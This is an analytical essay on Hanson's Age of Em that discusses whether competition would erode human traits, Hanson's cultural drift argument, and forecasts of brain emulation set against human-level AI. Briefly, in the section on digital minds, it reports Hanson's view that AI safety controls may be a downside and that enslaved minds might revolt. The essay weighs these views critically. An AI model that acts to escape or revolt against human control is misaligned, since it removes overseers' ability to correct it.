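*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways in which competing uploads might lose what makes human life valuable.

In the first scenario, uploads outsource parts of their thinking to specialized modules. An upload that can hire an arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic, and it can hire others for language or even for decisions about its personal life. Uploads that keep doing this work themselves are less efficient and lose out to rivals that outsource it. Eventually the economy might consist of modules that trade with one another, with nobody conscious left to enjoy the wealth.

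In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work. People enjoy music, jokes, games and friendship because those tastes helped their ancestors, but the same tastes may not help uploads. The earlier example shows that a small advantage would be enough to bring this scenario about, and an em that spent 5% of its time on play, with no benefit to its work, would give its rivals an advantage of just over 5%.

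Play and art might survive competition because they show off a person's qualities, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts this, because uploads don't need to attract mates in order to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. In *Superintelligence 17*, a discussion of his later book, a reader asked why men don't already court women with audited accounts of their wealth and fitness. Another replied that the first man to try it would look odd, which is a bad signal. Display could therefore outlast its usefulness for a while, but this would only weakly protect play and art in a population that competes as hard as ems would.

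Bostrom considers banning such minds, but some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and copying could turn a few of them into a large population. He prefers to change the economic incentives, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that still enjoy their lives. A single country that tried this would fall behind the others, so he concludes that only a world authority without rivals could do it. This authority might be a democratic world government, an alliance of leading powers or even a self-enforcing moral code.

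Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and he acknowledges that the parts of a human mind may work best together. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asks again whether the most efficient work would be any fun and whether outsourcing could end consciousness.

### How long ems would stay human

If ems soon stopped resembling people, Hanson's comparisons with people would stop working. Several reviewers make this their main objection, but for different reasons.

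Caplan thinks selection alone would be enough to give employers docile workers. He asks on Econlib why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, most of the details in Hanson's book would be roughly the opposite of what would happen. Hanson replies that workers today already accept far more ranking and control than foragers would have, and remain recognisably human. This answers much of the objection, because selection among existing people can by itself produce only people, even if they are the most obedient workaholics alive.

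Alexander's objection is stronger because it involves changing the minds. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant drug to one region of an em's brain, without side effects elsewhere, and increase the dose whenever the em's thoughts wandered. They could suppress sexual desire, as some antidepressants already do. Worst of all, they could control an em's reward centre so that it only ever wanted to do its current task. Researchers would quickly learn how to make such changes, because they could run controlled trials on thousands of identical copies and restore any they damaged. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of these ems and one of algorithms that trade only with one another.

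Companies would have a clear incentive to alter ems. A commenter on Hanson's blog suggested that an em altered to do the same work with 10% less computing could take over an industry, and that its makers could live on the licence fees. Another commenter, on Econlib, expected companies to work out which parts of a mind made it intelligent and which made it human, and then remove the human parts.

Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that the human parts of a mind are useful. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and love and friendship help people build alliances. He adds that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, is the kind of person an em economy would copy without changes. In the book, Hanson expects ems to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting,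 but not to lose any major human capacity, because minds are too complex to redesign. His reply to Alexander covers only the early em era.

The disagreement is therefore largely about time. At 1,000 times human speed, even a two-year em era would contain 2,000 years of experience. In that time, researchers with unlimited copies to experiment on would probably manage more than minor adjustments. His reply is much more convincing for the first weeks or months, when engineers would have only a few reliable changes and employers would still depend on ordinary human judgement.

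Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, also thinks the em era might soon turn into something more radical. In aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he connects Alexander's fears with Bostrom's and says that economists don't yet have good tools for analysing such a world. He also warns that each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to be true. Baum (2017), in the journal *Futures*, calls the book by far the most detailed account of an em world and a rich starting point for further study, but finds its case for welcoming that world unpersuasive.

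Hanson claims only that his analysis should be useful for understanding at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions hold, or 10% without assuming them. His forecasts about speed, spurs and cooling could still hold if em minds changed greatly, because any software worker would face similar costs, but his forecasts about romance, religion and clan loyalty would not.

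## Whether ems could restart cultural evolution

When Hanson wrote *The Age of Em*, he expected people to keep innovating until ems arrived. He now thinks innovation could stop for centuries, because human culture has lost much of its ability to correct its mistakes. He argues that ems or AI might repair this, but only if they arrive in time and people let them develop cultures of their own.

### Norms that nobody can change alone

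People learn much of what they know by copying one another, and useful habits spread because people copy those who do well. A fisher can try a new net on her own, and her neighbours will adopt it if she catches more fish. Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that this kind of cultural evolution works better than ever, which is why technology and business practices improve so quickly.

Hanson worries about norms that a whole society enforces, such as when to marry, how long to study and how much attention parents should give their children. Neighbours, employers and courts pressure anyone who breaks such a norm alone. The norm can therefore improve only if separate societies follow different versions, and the less successful societies shrink or copy the others. His example in Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* is paying for human organs, which he says only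 Iran allows. Other countries can learn whether the policy works well only by watching Iran.

For comparison, a company's culture is hard to change from inside, but companies with bad cultures lose business to their rivals. Hanson says industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones, and takes this as a sign that selection between cultures matters more than improvement within them. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of industry differ in many other ways.

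He told Ivan that four conditions decide whether selection keeps shared norms useful, and that all four have got worse since 1700:

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, whose elites share one world culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease destroyed struggling cultures | Mostly differences in fertility, which take centuries to matter |
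| Outside change | The world economy doubled about every 1,000 years | It doubles about every 20 years |
| Change from within | Most cultures tried to stay as they were | Activists and youth movements try to change norms |

Hanson calls the result cultural drift. He uses "drift" to mean any change that selection does not constrain, including predictable change, such as people returning to habits that poverty and danger once suppressed. Biologists use "genetic drift" more narrowly, to mean random change.

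In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, he accepts that weak selection would do little harm if people kept the norms their ancestors had tested, or changed them for good reasons. He thinks they do neither, because activists gain prestige by changing norms long before anyone can see the effects, and people mostly use reason to defend norms they have absorbed. He may underrate people's ability to correct norms deliberately. Smoking lost status in many countries because researchers showed that it kills, and no society had to collapse first. But norms about family and schooling take generations to show their full effects, so good evidence about them is much harder to get.

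### A toy model of drift

A toy model, which is not Hanson's, makes the argument more precise. Let $x$ be the distance between a society's norm and the value that would serve it best. In each step, selection removes a fraction $k$ of that distance, and random change adds an amount $e$ with a typical size of $\sigma$:

$$x' = (1-k)\,x + e .$$

After many steps, the typical distance settles at

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2}} .$$

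| Case | $k$ | $\sigma$ | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong selection | 0.2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Weak selection | 0.02 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Strong selection, larger random changes | 0.2 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Weak selection, 1,000 times as many steps a year | 0.02 | 1 | 5.0 |

Cutting selection to a tenth of its strength triples a culture's typical distance from the best norm. Restoring selection doesn't reduce that distance if random changes also become three times as large. Running a culture 1,000 times faster changes how soon it reaches that distance, but not the distance itself. So ems would help only if selection grew stronger relative to random change.

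Weak selection does even more damage when the best norm keeps moving. If the best norm moves by $m$ each step, the society's norm trails it by $m/k$ on average. That gap equals five steps of movement under strong selection and 50 under weak selection.

Nobody has measured $k$ or $\sigma$ for a real norm, so the model can show which conditions Hanson's argument depends on, but not whether the argument is true.

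### Falling fertility and the innovation deadline

Hanson's main evidence is that people are having fewer children. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep a stable size without migration. According to the Bush Center's *Our incredible shrinking planet*, the United Nations estimates that over 70% of people live in countries below that level, and projects that world population will peak in 2084.

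Even a modest shortfall in fertility greatly reduces the number of future births if it lasts. Geruso and Spears (2023) consider a world that settles permanently at the fertility of the United States. In that world, fewer than 30 billion more people would be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Each generation would have only about four fifths as many births as the one before, so all future generations together would have about five times as many births as the next generation alone.

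Fewer people would mean a smaller economy, and Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he supposes that the economy keeps growing for 30 years and then shrinks forever, halving every $H$ years. The total output of a shrinking economy is finite. He asks how many years, $T$, an economy that kept doubling every $D$ years would need to produce the same total:

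$$D\,(2^{T/D}-1) = H, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = D\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{H}{D}\right).$$

With $D$ at 23.9 years, adding the first 30 years gives:

| Births per woman | Halving time | Innovation left, in years at past rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |

The figure in the last row is slightly too high. If 2.1 births per woman keep a population stable, 1.68 would halve it in about 93 years, which leaves 85 years of innovation. Hanson thinks the simple model overstates the total because real growth would slow before it reversed. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he puts the remainder at "a bit over a half century". But the date of the peak matters more than these details. If growth lasted until the United Nations' date of 2084, the middle row would rise from 73 years to about 103.

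Hanson expects today's civilisation to decline much as Rome did, and small religious groups with large families to replace it. The Amish number about 400,000 and double every 20 years. If that growth continued, and the rest of the world's population halved every 60 years from the 2050s, the Amish would outnumber everyone else in about 225 years. Innovation would restart eventually, but Hanson doubts that such groups would value open inquiry, democracy or equality between the sexes.

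### How well the evidence holds up

In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with Thompson, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explains that the usual fertility rate is an estimate, and that demographers learn how many children women really had only once the women are about 50. When women postpone children, the yearly rate can fall further than the number they eventually have. This makes exact forecasts uncertain, but it hardly removes the downward trend. Fernández-Villaverde has said that the number of children born each year may already have peaked.

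It's less clear that drift is the cause. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, gave a different explanation in a 1985 book and again in Walker's 2024 interview *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*. They argue that people copy the whole way of life of those they admire, including family size. In a farming village, the most admired person may be the one who grows the most yams and can feed six children, but in a modern society it is the teacher or official, who studied for years and started a family late to get the job, and people who copy them have small families too. Richerson adds that people now spend more time with colleagues, who have no interest in whether they have children, and less with relatives, who do.

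Boyd and Richerson agree with Hanson that the world's cultures vary little in these respects, but they know of no law that makes cultural evolution favour larger families. A habit can spread because prestigious people have it, even if it leaves the people who have it with fewer descendants. On their account, cultural evolution could produce low fertility while working normally, so low fertility alone can't prove that it has broken down.

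A commenter on *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* offers a simpler, economic explanation for low birth rates, which is that women earn more, children's labour is worth less and fewer children die. The commenter adds that Japan didn't lower its birth rate just to copy the West. But economics can't fully explain the decline, because the Amish live in the same rich country as other Americans and have far more children. Richerson thinks they do so because they keep their own standards of prestige and live among relatives. Even so, their growth may not last. He says that Mormon families have already shrunk most of the way to the average, and he has read that the Hutterites, a farming group related to the Amish, now have five or six children, down from seven.

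Variety between nations may not be falling either. Hanson discusses the best evidence on this in *World Value Drift*, a post about surveys of 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Values moved apart over that period, mainly because rich Western countries became more tolerant of things like divorce and homosexuality while Asia and Africa changed little. The spread between countries in attitudes to homosexuality grew by 141%. Hanson calls this mildly good news, but argues that the differences have little to do with fertility and that elites everywhere probably follow the Western trend. His point about fertility is fair, but his claim about elites is a guess, because national averages are weak evidence of what elites value.

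The argument's weakest step is from falling population to the end of innovation. Boyd told Walker that larger populations bring sharply diminishing returns in models of cultural learning, and that universities and laboratories have made progress less dependent on population size. He would worry about a population of 100,000, not one in the billions. Hanson answers in *Culture Policy Is Neglected* that Boyd probably doesn't know the economic research. They may partly be discussing different things, since Boyd's models mostly concern how much skill a population can maintain, while the economists' models concern how fast it finds new ideas. A smaller world population might keep all its technology but improve it only slowly.

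Hanson cites a growth model by Charles Jones, but in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview, Ivan points out that Jones says his results are not a forecast. Innovation has also been so uneven across history that population can hardly be its main cause. A shrinking population would probably slow innovation, but the idea that innovation would nearly stop within a century comes from one simple model. Hanson also doubted that human-level AI would arrive before his deadline. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this quite pessimistic, and AI's progress since then has made it look more so.

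### What ems would change

Ems would solve the population problem most directly, because factories could make replacements for missing workers without anyone raising children. The economy could keep growing and funding research while the human population shrank.

Selection would also return, because once copying had pushed wages down to subsistence, ems could no longer afford costly habits. Hanson writes in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that ems could fall to poverty, disease and war as easily as people did several centuries ago. A commenter there asks whether a virtual world could prevent these things, especially disease. It probably could, but even a healthy em would stop running if it couldn't pay for its hardware.

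This selects individual ems and clans, but Hanson's problem concerns norms that everyone shares. Suppose every em city has a law that makes new projects wait a year for approval. The law slows all clans equally, so none loses ground to another and the law survives. Competition would threaten it only if some city dropped it and began to outgrow the rest. Hanson himself told Ivan that AI would plausibly fix one of the four conditions, selection, but that this might not be enough.

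Much depends on cultural variety. Hanson expects the arrival of digital minds to create some, because people would have to rethink many norms at once and different groups would do it differently. For example, a society of copies would need new rules about inheritance, marriage and voting, and countries would have no obvious reason to all choose the same ones. But he also expects travel and communication to keep getting cheaper and cities to keep growing, which would push the world towards a single culture.

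His own em scenario would make this worse. Most ems would be copies of perhaps a thousand very successful people, largely from the international elite that he blames for today's lack of variety, and they would live in a few dense cities. Clans might develop separate customs, but they would start with much less cultural variety than humanity has now.

Ems may experience more time than humans do in which to adjust to each doubling of the economy, an advantage Hanson doesn't mention. He expects digital minds to face even faster outside change than humans do, which is true by the calendar. But even if the economy doubled every month, a typical em would experience about 83 years per doubling, roughly four times the 20 or so that a human experiences today. Em culture would also have that much longer to drift, and Hanson sees no reason why digital minds would drift less than people do if they inherit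 the same admiration for cultural activists.

### Neither loved nor feared too much

Hanson's remedies are unattractive or nearly impossible for humans. War and famine would restore selection but cause terrible harm, and splitting the world into isolated communities would slow innovation. Markets could do the selecting if people let them run more of life. Hanson told Ivan that for-profit orphanages would produce plenty of children if they could sell the children at 18, but that most people hate such ideas.

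He is more hopeful about digital minds. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he observes that people who oppose more capitalism in their own lives seem to mind it less among AIs. Companies could run AIs with many different cultures, and the less profitable cultures would disappear. He thinks this could end drift if people neither love nor hate AI too much.

If people loved AIs, they might give them rights and protect them from markets as they protect humans. A generous minimum wage for ems, for instance, would let unprofitable customs survive. If people feared AIs, they might legally require them to follow human values. Digital minds could then have no separate culture, and would drift along with the humans who controlled them. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson calls this a neglected downside of AI safety work. He adds that minds kept as slaves might eventually revolt, with bad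 results for humans.

If drift is real, so is the harm he describes, but it would build up slowly. He estimates that humanity has more than half a century of innovation left, so 10 or 20 years of tight control would not use that up. A mistake with uncontrolled AI might be impossible to reverse. His argument is therefore much stronger against permanent control than against caution at the start.

Ems and AI would probably fail his condition in different ways. Some people would want to protect an em as a relative or friend who had survived death, while others, as Caplan predicts, would see only a useful program. AI has no former life to inspire such loyalty, so fear is likely to be its bigger obstacle.

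### Adaptive for whom?

A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* objects that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several senses. It can mean that a culture spreads well, that a culture helps its members raise children, or that an AI earns profit for its owner, who then runs more copies of it. These can conflict. A company that demands very long hours may make money and attract imitators while its employees have few children. The commenter thinks that capitalism itself lowers birth rates, so it is odd to propose more of it as a solution to a problem that Hanson identified through falling fertility.

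The objection works well for humans but less well for ems. An em has no childhood to pay for, and whoever earns more can buy more copies, so the most profitable ems would usually have the most descendants. But the cultures that survive might not be good ones. Another commenter on the same post asks why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out entirely. Competition might also remove play or even consciousness, as Bostrom feared. Hanson cares most about open inquiry, and he admitted to Ivan that he isn't convinced capitalism would favour it, at least on abstract subjects. He advises choosing the few things one values most and combining them with whatever is adaptive, so that they survive together.

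*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a related puzzle about why drift would be a problem for humanity as a whole. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection has worked as it should. Hanson replied there that people value things about their culture that its replacement would destroy, and that the fall of such a global culture would do widespread damage. This makes his worry easier to understand, but it also weakens the case for ems, because someone who wants to save liberal values from the Amish has little reason to welcome em cultures that might discard those values much sooner.

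### How ems and AI would inherit culture

Ems would start with a human upbringing and, if their plasticity worked, would keep learning norms from those around them, much as people do. This would make em culture easier to predict than AI culture, at least at first, but ems would also inherit human status-seeking.

Ems could also restart old members of their clan, which no human culture can do. If a clan disliked how its values had changed, it could run fresh copies from the original scan. In the toy model, this would return a norm to what it was on the day of the scan. That would limit random change, but help only while the old norm suited current conditions.

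AI learns culture mostly from what people have written. Boyd expects "AI will be cultural", though he told Walker he has no idea how it will work. AIs might copy the most successful among them, as people do. Richerson cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that language models have made humanity's accumulated knowledge available very efficiently. He isn't sure the models have anything like the human habit of copying whoever succeeds, which filters out bad ideas. Developers can retrain a model and replace every copy at once. A company could use this to try thousands of AI cultures, or to impose a single one everywhere.

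Hanson thinks that ems and AI would differ less than this suggests. He told Ivan that engineers make AI in the image of humans, so it will probably take its main values from culture and can drift in the same way. His critic in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* sees a larger gap, because present training methods are a long way from producing anything like a well-behaved human, whereas a digital human might go far towards solving the problem of giving machines acceptable values. If that is right, people would have less reason to control ems tightly, and ems would have a better chance than AI of developing the separate cultures that Hanson's remedy requires. But Hanson's argument about innovation requires only machines that can do the work of missing researchers, and AI could do that work without anyone scanning a brain.

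## Whether emulation or human-level AI would come first

Recent forecasts put human-level AI well ahead of emulation, usually by decades. The earliest of them expect a model of a whole human brain in the 2040s, and that model would not copy any particular person. Several recent forecasts for human-level AI centre on the 2030s. Hanson expected emulation to come first, mainly because AI was advancing slowly when he made the argument.

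### When emulation might arrive

Schons bases his forecast on more than 3,500 hours of research with colleagues and discussions with over 50 researchers. If someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, so his range for a human emulation extends almost to 2100. He also expects the first human model to be generic, so an em of a recognisable person would come later.

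Even his date for the mouse looks early beside other estimates. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* says researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse brain's wiring. Among the institute's own scientists, Ila Fiete thinks it could be possible to transfer a mind to a machine, while Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with present knowledge. Davy Deng, a student there who works on digital models of small animals' brains, says that when he mentions whole-brain emulation, people in Silicon Valley lean forward and people in Boston look suspicious. Forecasts probably depend a good deal on which of these groups makes them.

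A larger group gave later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

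| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Participants had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the human median is less exact than it looks. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the others replied, but enthusiasm for emulation is unlikely to explain who took part, because the invitation described a survey about memory and gave no details of the questions.

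The survey answers are somewhat inconsistent. Respondents were also asked how likely it was that a complete structural map of an animal's brain, plus detailed recordings of its cells, would be enough in theory to make an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 62%, and it fell to 40% without recordings from that animal. It's hard to see how someone with those doubts could be 90% sure of a human emulation by any date, so respondents were probably overconfident about the late end of the range.

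An older forecast used a computer model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation needs affordable hardware, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Emulation arrives when the last of these does:

$$T = \max\left(T_{\text{hardware}},\; T_{\text{scanning}},\; T_{\text{neuroscience}}\right) .$$

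A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Sandberg's model picked the level of detail an emulation would need, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for the price of computing, and a start date within 30 years for serious work on scanning. Scanning then took about ten years on average, and the time needed for neuroscience was much less certain.

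Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of cases and neuroscience in 35%. If hardware held emulation back, people would have some warning, because they would see emulated animals well before emulated humans. A late breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, in a field that most people thought had stalled.

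Sandberg says the dates mostly combine his own guesses. Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that, in an earlier version, the price of computing approached a permanent floor by about 2040. That version gave a median date of 2059, and hardware never became good enough in 51% of runs. Using different price data cut these failures to 20% of runs but moved the median to 2064. Computing now looks like the smaller obstacle. Schons thinks the main problem is a lack of biological data, so the date depends mostly on neuroscience, which Sandberg found the hardest part to estimate.

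### When human-level AI might arrive

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Alexander, who reviewed *The Age of Em*, puts the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines human-level AI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs. He argues that AI is already clever enough, because it can answer quantum physics questions that demand more intelligence than most office work. He thinks it is held back because it gets confused, makes things up, has little grasp of its situation and is poor at acting on its own.

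Other forecasters track a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after three months of new evidence.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites surveys in which employees of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, estimated how much AI sped up their coding. Their estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain over working without AI therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. After allowing for an unusually strong model near the end of the period, the update puts the doubling time at about three and a half months. Employees probably overestimate the gain, but this could explain the growth only if they now overestimated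 it much more than before.

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But AI still falls short of doing nearly all the mental work people are paid for. It does best at large software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check, as the title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests, and the results of a lot of office work are harder to check.

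Even so, some people who follow AI closely have recently decided that their forecasts were too cautious. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his date earlier by a similar amount. The Redwood Research author had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but now expects it to be noticeably faster, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research.

### Comparing the dates

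The forecasts cover different events and give different levels of confidence, but the order is clear:

| Forecast | Event | Early date | Middle date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs | 2027 (25%) | 2034 | 2045 (75%) |
| Schons | Generic model of a human brain | late 2040s | not given | late 2090s |
| Sandberg | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 2053 (25%) | 2064 | 2080 (75%) |
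| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Human emulation | 2075 (10%) | 2125 | 2200 (90%) |

Emulation could still come first if AI stalled. Alexander's three dates lie close to a curve on which the chance that human-level AI still hasn't arrived halves every 11 years:

$$P(\text{no human-level AI by year } t) \approx 0.5 \times 2^{-(t-2034)/11} .$$

If emulation were certain to arrive in 2048, it would have about a 21% chance of arriving before human-level AI. The chance falls to about 10% if emulation's arrival is instead spread over Sandberg's dates, and to between 1% and 2% with the neuroscientists' dates.

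All three figures are probably too high, because they rest on the assumption that the two technologies are independent. Cheaper computers help both, so if emulation comes early, AI probably will too. The figures also depend heavily on one person's forecast for AI, and someone who expected AI to take a century would get very different results.

### What experts expect the first digital mind to be

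Caviola and Saad (2025) asked about the order more directly in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Participants divided 100% among the possible kinds of first "digital mind", which the survey defined as a computer system capable of subjective experience.

| First digital mind | Median | Mean |
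|---|---|---|
| AI built by machine learning | 50% | 47.1% |
| None, ever | 20% | 24.5% |
| Simulation or emulation of a human or animal brain | 15% | 18.0% |
| Something else, such as brain-like hardware | 10% | 12.2% |

The 15% probably overstates the chance that emulation will arrive before human-level AI, because AI that did every job without feeling anything would not count as a digital mind. Participants thought brain emulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience at all (88% against 70%), so some of the 15% may cover futures in which AI takes over most work first and an emulation later becomes the first conscious machine. In a separate question, 89% of participants judged digital minds of any kind unlikely to arrive before human-level AI.

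Participants favoured AI mainly because it already exists and companies are investing heavily in it. They also pointed to the record of brain simulation. One said that the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, had missed its ambitious goals. The sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely, though this wouldn't obviously favour AI over emulation.

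### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The total is probably no more than 5,000 if it includes everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

The difference in money is even larger. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, estimates that emulation receives in the low tens of millions of dollars a year and AI receives hundreds of billions, roughly 10,000 times as much. The memo takes most of its evidence about brain emulation from Zanichelli and colleagues, and djbinder used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and writing. Its figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

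Brain research in general has richer supporters than emulation does. According to *Digital minds in 2025*, the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years, or about $60 million a year, studying how the brain produces experience, thought and behaviour. If all of that went to emulation, which is not the plan, it could multiply emulation's budget several times and still be negligible beside spending on AI.

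Money alone couldn't help emulation catch up with AI quickly. An extra billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times what the field now spends in a year, but few people know how to do the work, and it would take years to train more and build laboratories for them. If human-level AI is less than five years away, such an investment would probably have almost no useful effect before it arrives, according to the memo. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means it more than triples each year.

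According to the memo, spending as much on emulation as on AI would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but probably no one will do so before human-level AI arrives. Investors have a good reason to prefer AI, because a half-finished AI can already write code or answer customers' questions, and the income pays for the next version, while a half-finished emulation of a human can't do a job.

### Hanson's case for emulation first

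Hanson expected emulation to come first for two main reasons. He thought that copying a mind should take less understanding than designing one, and veteran AI researchers told him that their fields had covered only a small part of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years.

He still held this view of AI in September 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several, for these reasons:

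- **Earlier booms.** People had been just as impressed by demonstrations in previous waves of excitement about AI, including those of the 1960s and 1990s. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, didn't look out of line with them.
- **Small steps.** Most innovation consists of many small improvements. If AI was still far from human level, it was unlikely to cover the remaining distance in one leap.
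- **Experienced researchers.** He said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought the field was almost there.
- **Inconsistent surveys.** Researchers often said that human-level AI was 40 or 50 years away, but gave about twice as long when someone asked when most people would lose their jobs.

The comparison with earlier booms no longer holds, because none of them ended with AI writing most of its makers' software. Researchers who think human-level AI is close are also no longer hard to find. The point about small steps has held up better, since AI has improved through a long series of models rather than in a single jump. But small steps could rule out an early arrival only if they were also slow. Hanson was right that the survey answers were inconsistent, but he took the answer that implied a longer wait more seriously, whereas in 2026 the AI Futures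 Project's forecasters moved their dates earlier.

The claim about understanding is still true, but it is a much weaker argument now that AI developers have found a way to avoid designing a mind. They train a language model automatically and do not need to understand how it thinks, just as the makers of an em do not need to understand how a person thinks. Hanson compared emulation to moving an old program to a new machine, and AI to writing the program again by hand. Training is more like an automatic search for a new program that does the same work. It also uses text that people had already written, whereas emulation needs brain data that nobody has yet collected.

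A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that software at best vaguely inspired by biology would probably stay ahead of detailed emulations of human brains, because such software was already everywhere and the emulations didn't exist.

Hanson's estimates of when AI will arrive have become only slightly earlier since 2019. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed full human-level AI arriving in 60 to 90 years. He also argued that chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to what AI will do in the economy, and that automation has grown steadily even though computing power has grown exponentially.

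He has a point about benchmarks, because a model can pass a test and still be bad at the job. But the steady trend in automation comes from years when AI could do few office tasks, so it is weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do most of them.

If Hanson's dates for AI were right, emulation would usually arrive first in Sandberg's model, but the neuroscientists' median date for emulation, 2125, would still be later than AI. The disagreement about which comes first is therefore largely about when AI will arrive, though emulation might not come first even if AI develops very slowly.

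### Whether brain research could speed up AI

Researchers who learned enough to emulate a brain might use the knowledge to build AI instead. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a push for emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain. Participants in a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, had raised the same concern.

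*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* explains why this might happen. Extracting some useful abilities from the brain is easier than reproducing a whole person, so AI developers could benefit long before anyone had an em. The essay concludes that solving 5% to 95% of the problems of emulation would be quite bad, because it would speed up AI without producing an em. A commenter mostly agrees but thinks that some work, particularly mapping the wiring of whole brains, would do more good than harm.

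The memo finds that the effect is now close to zero. It lists the main advances behind modern AI and counts only two that drew directly on neuroscience: the neural network itself in 1958, and a design for processing images in 1989. The methods that made language models possible came almost entirely from engineering and mathematics. The memo guesses that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Spending that much on emulation would then bring AI forward by

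$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days} .$$

It also considers a bigger surprise, in which neuroscientists have a 20% chance each decade of discovering something that advances AI by five years. Neuroscience would then contribute 10% of AI progress on average, and the same $100 million would still save less than three days.

The effect is small partly because emulation research is a small field. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks, which is still small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of when AI will arrive.

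Emulation could come first only if AI stalled for decades. During those decades, researchers would be learning how brains work, and AI companies would have good reason to use what they learned. Brain research would matter much more to these companies than if current methods kept working, because they would be looking for new ideas. This weakens the case for emulation first in the situation where it looks most plausible.

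### How soon emulation could follow AI

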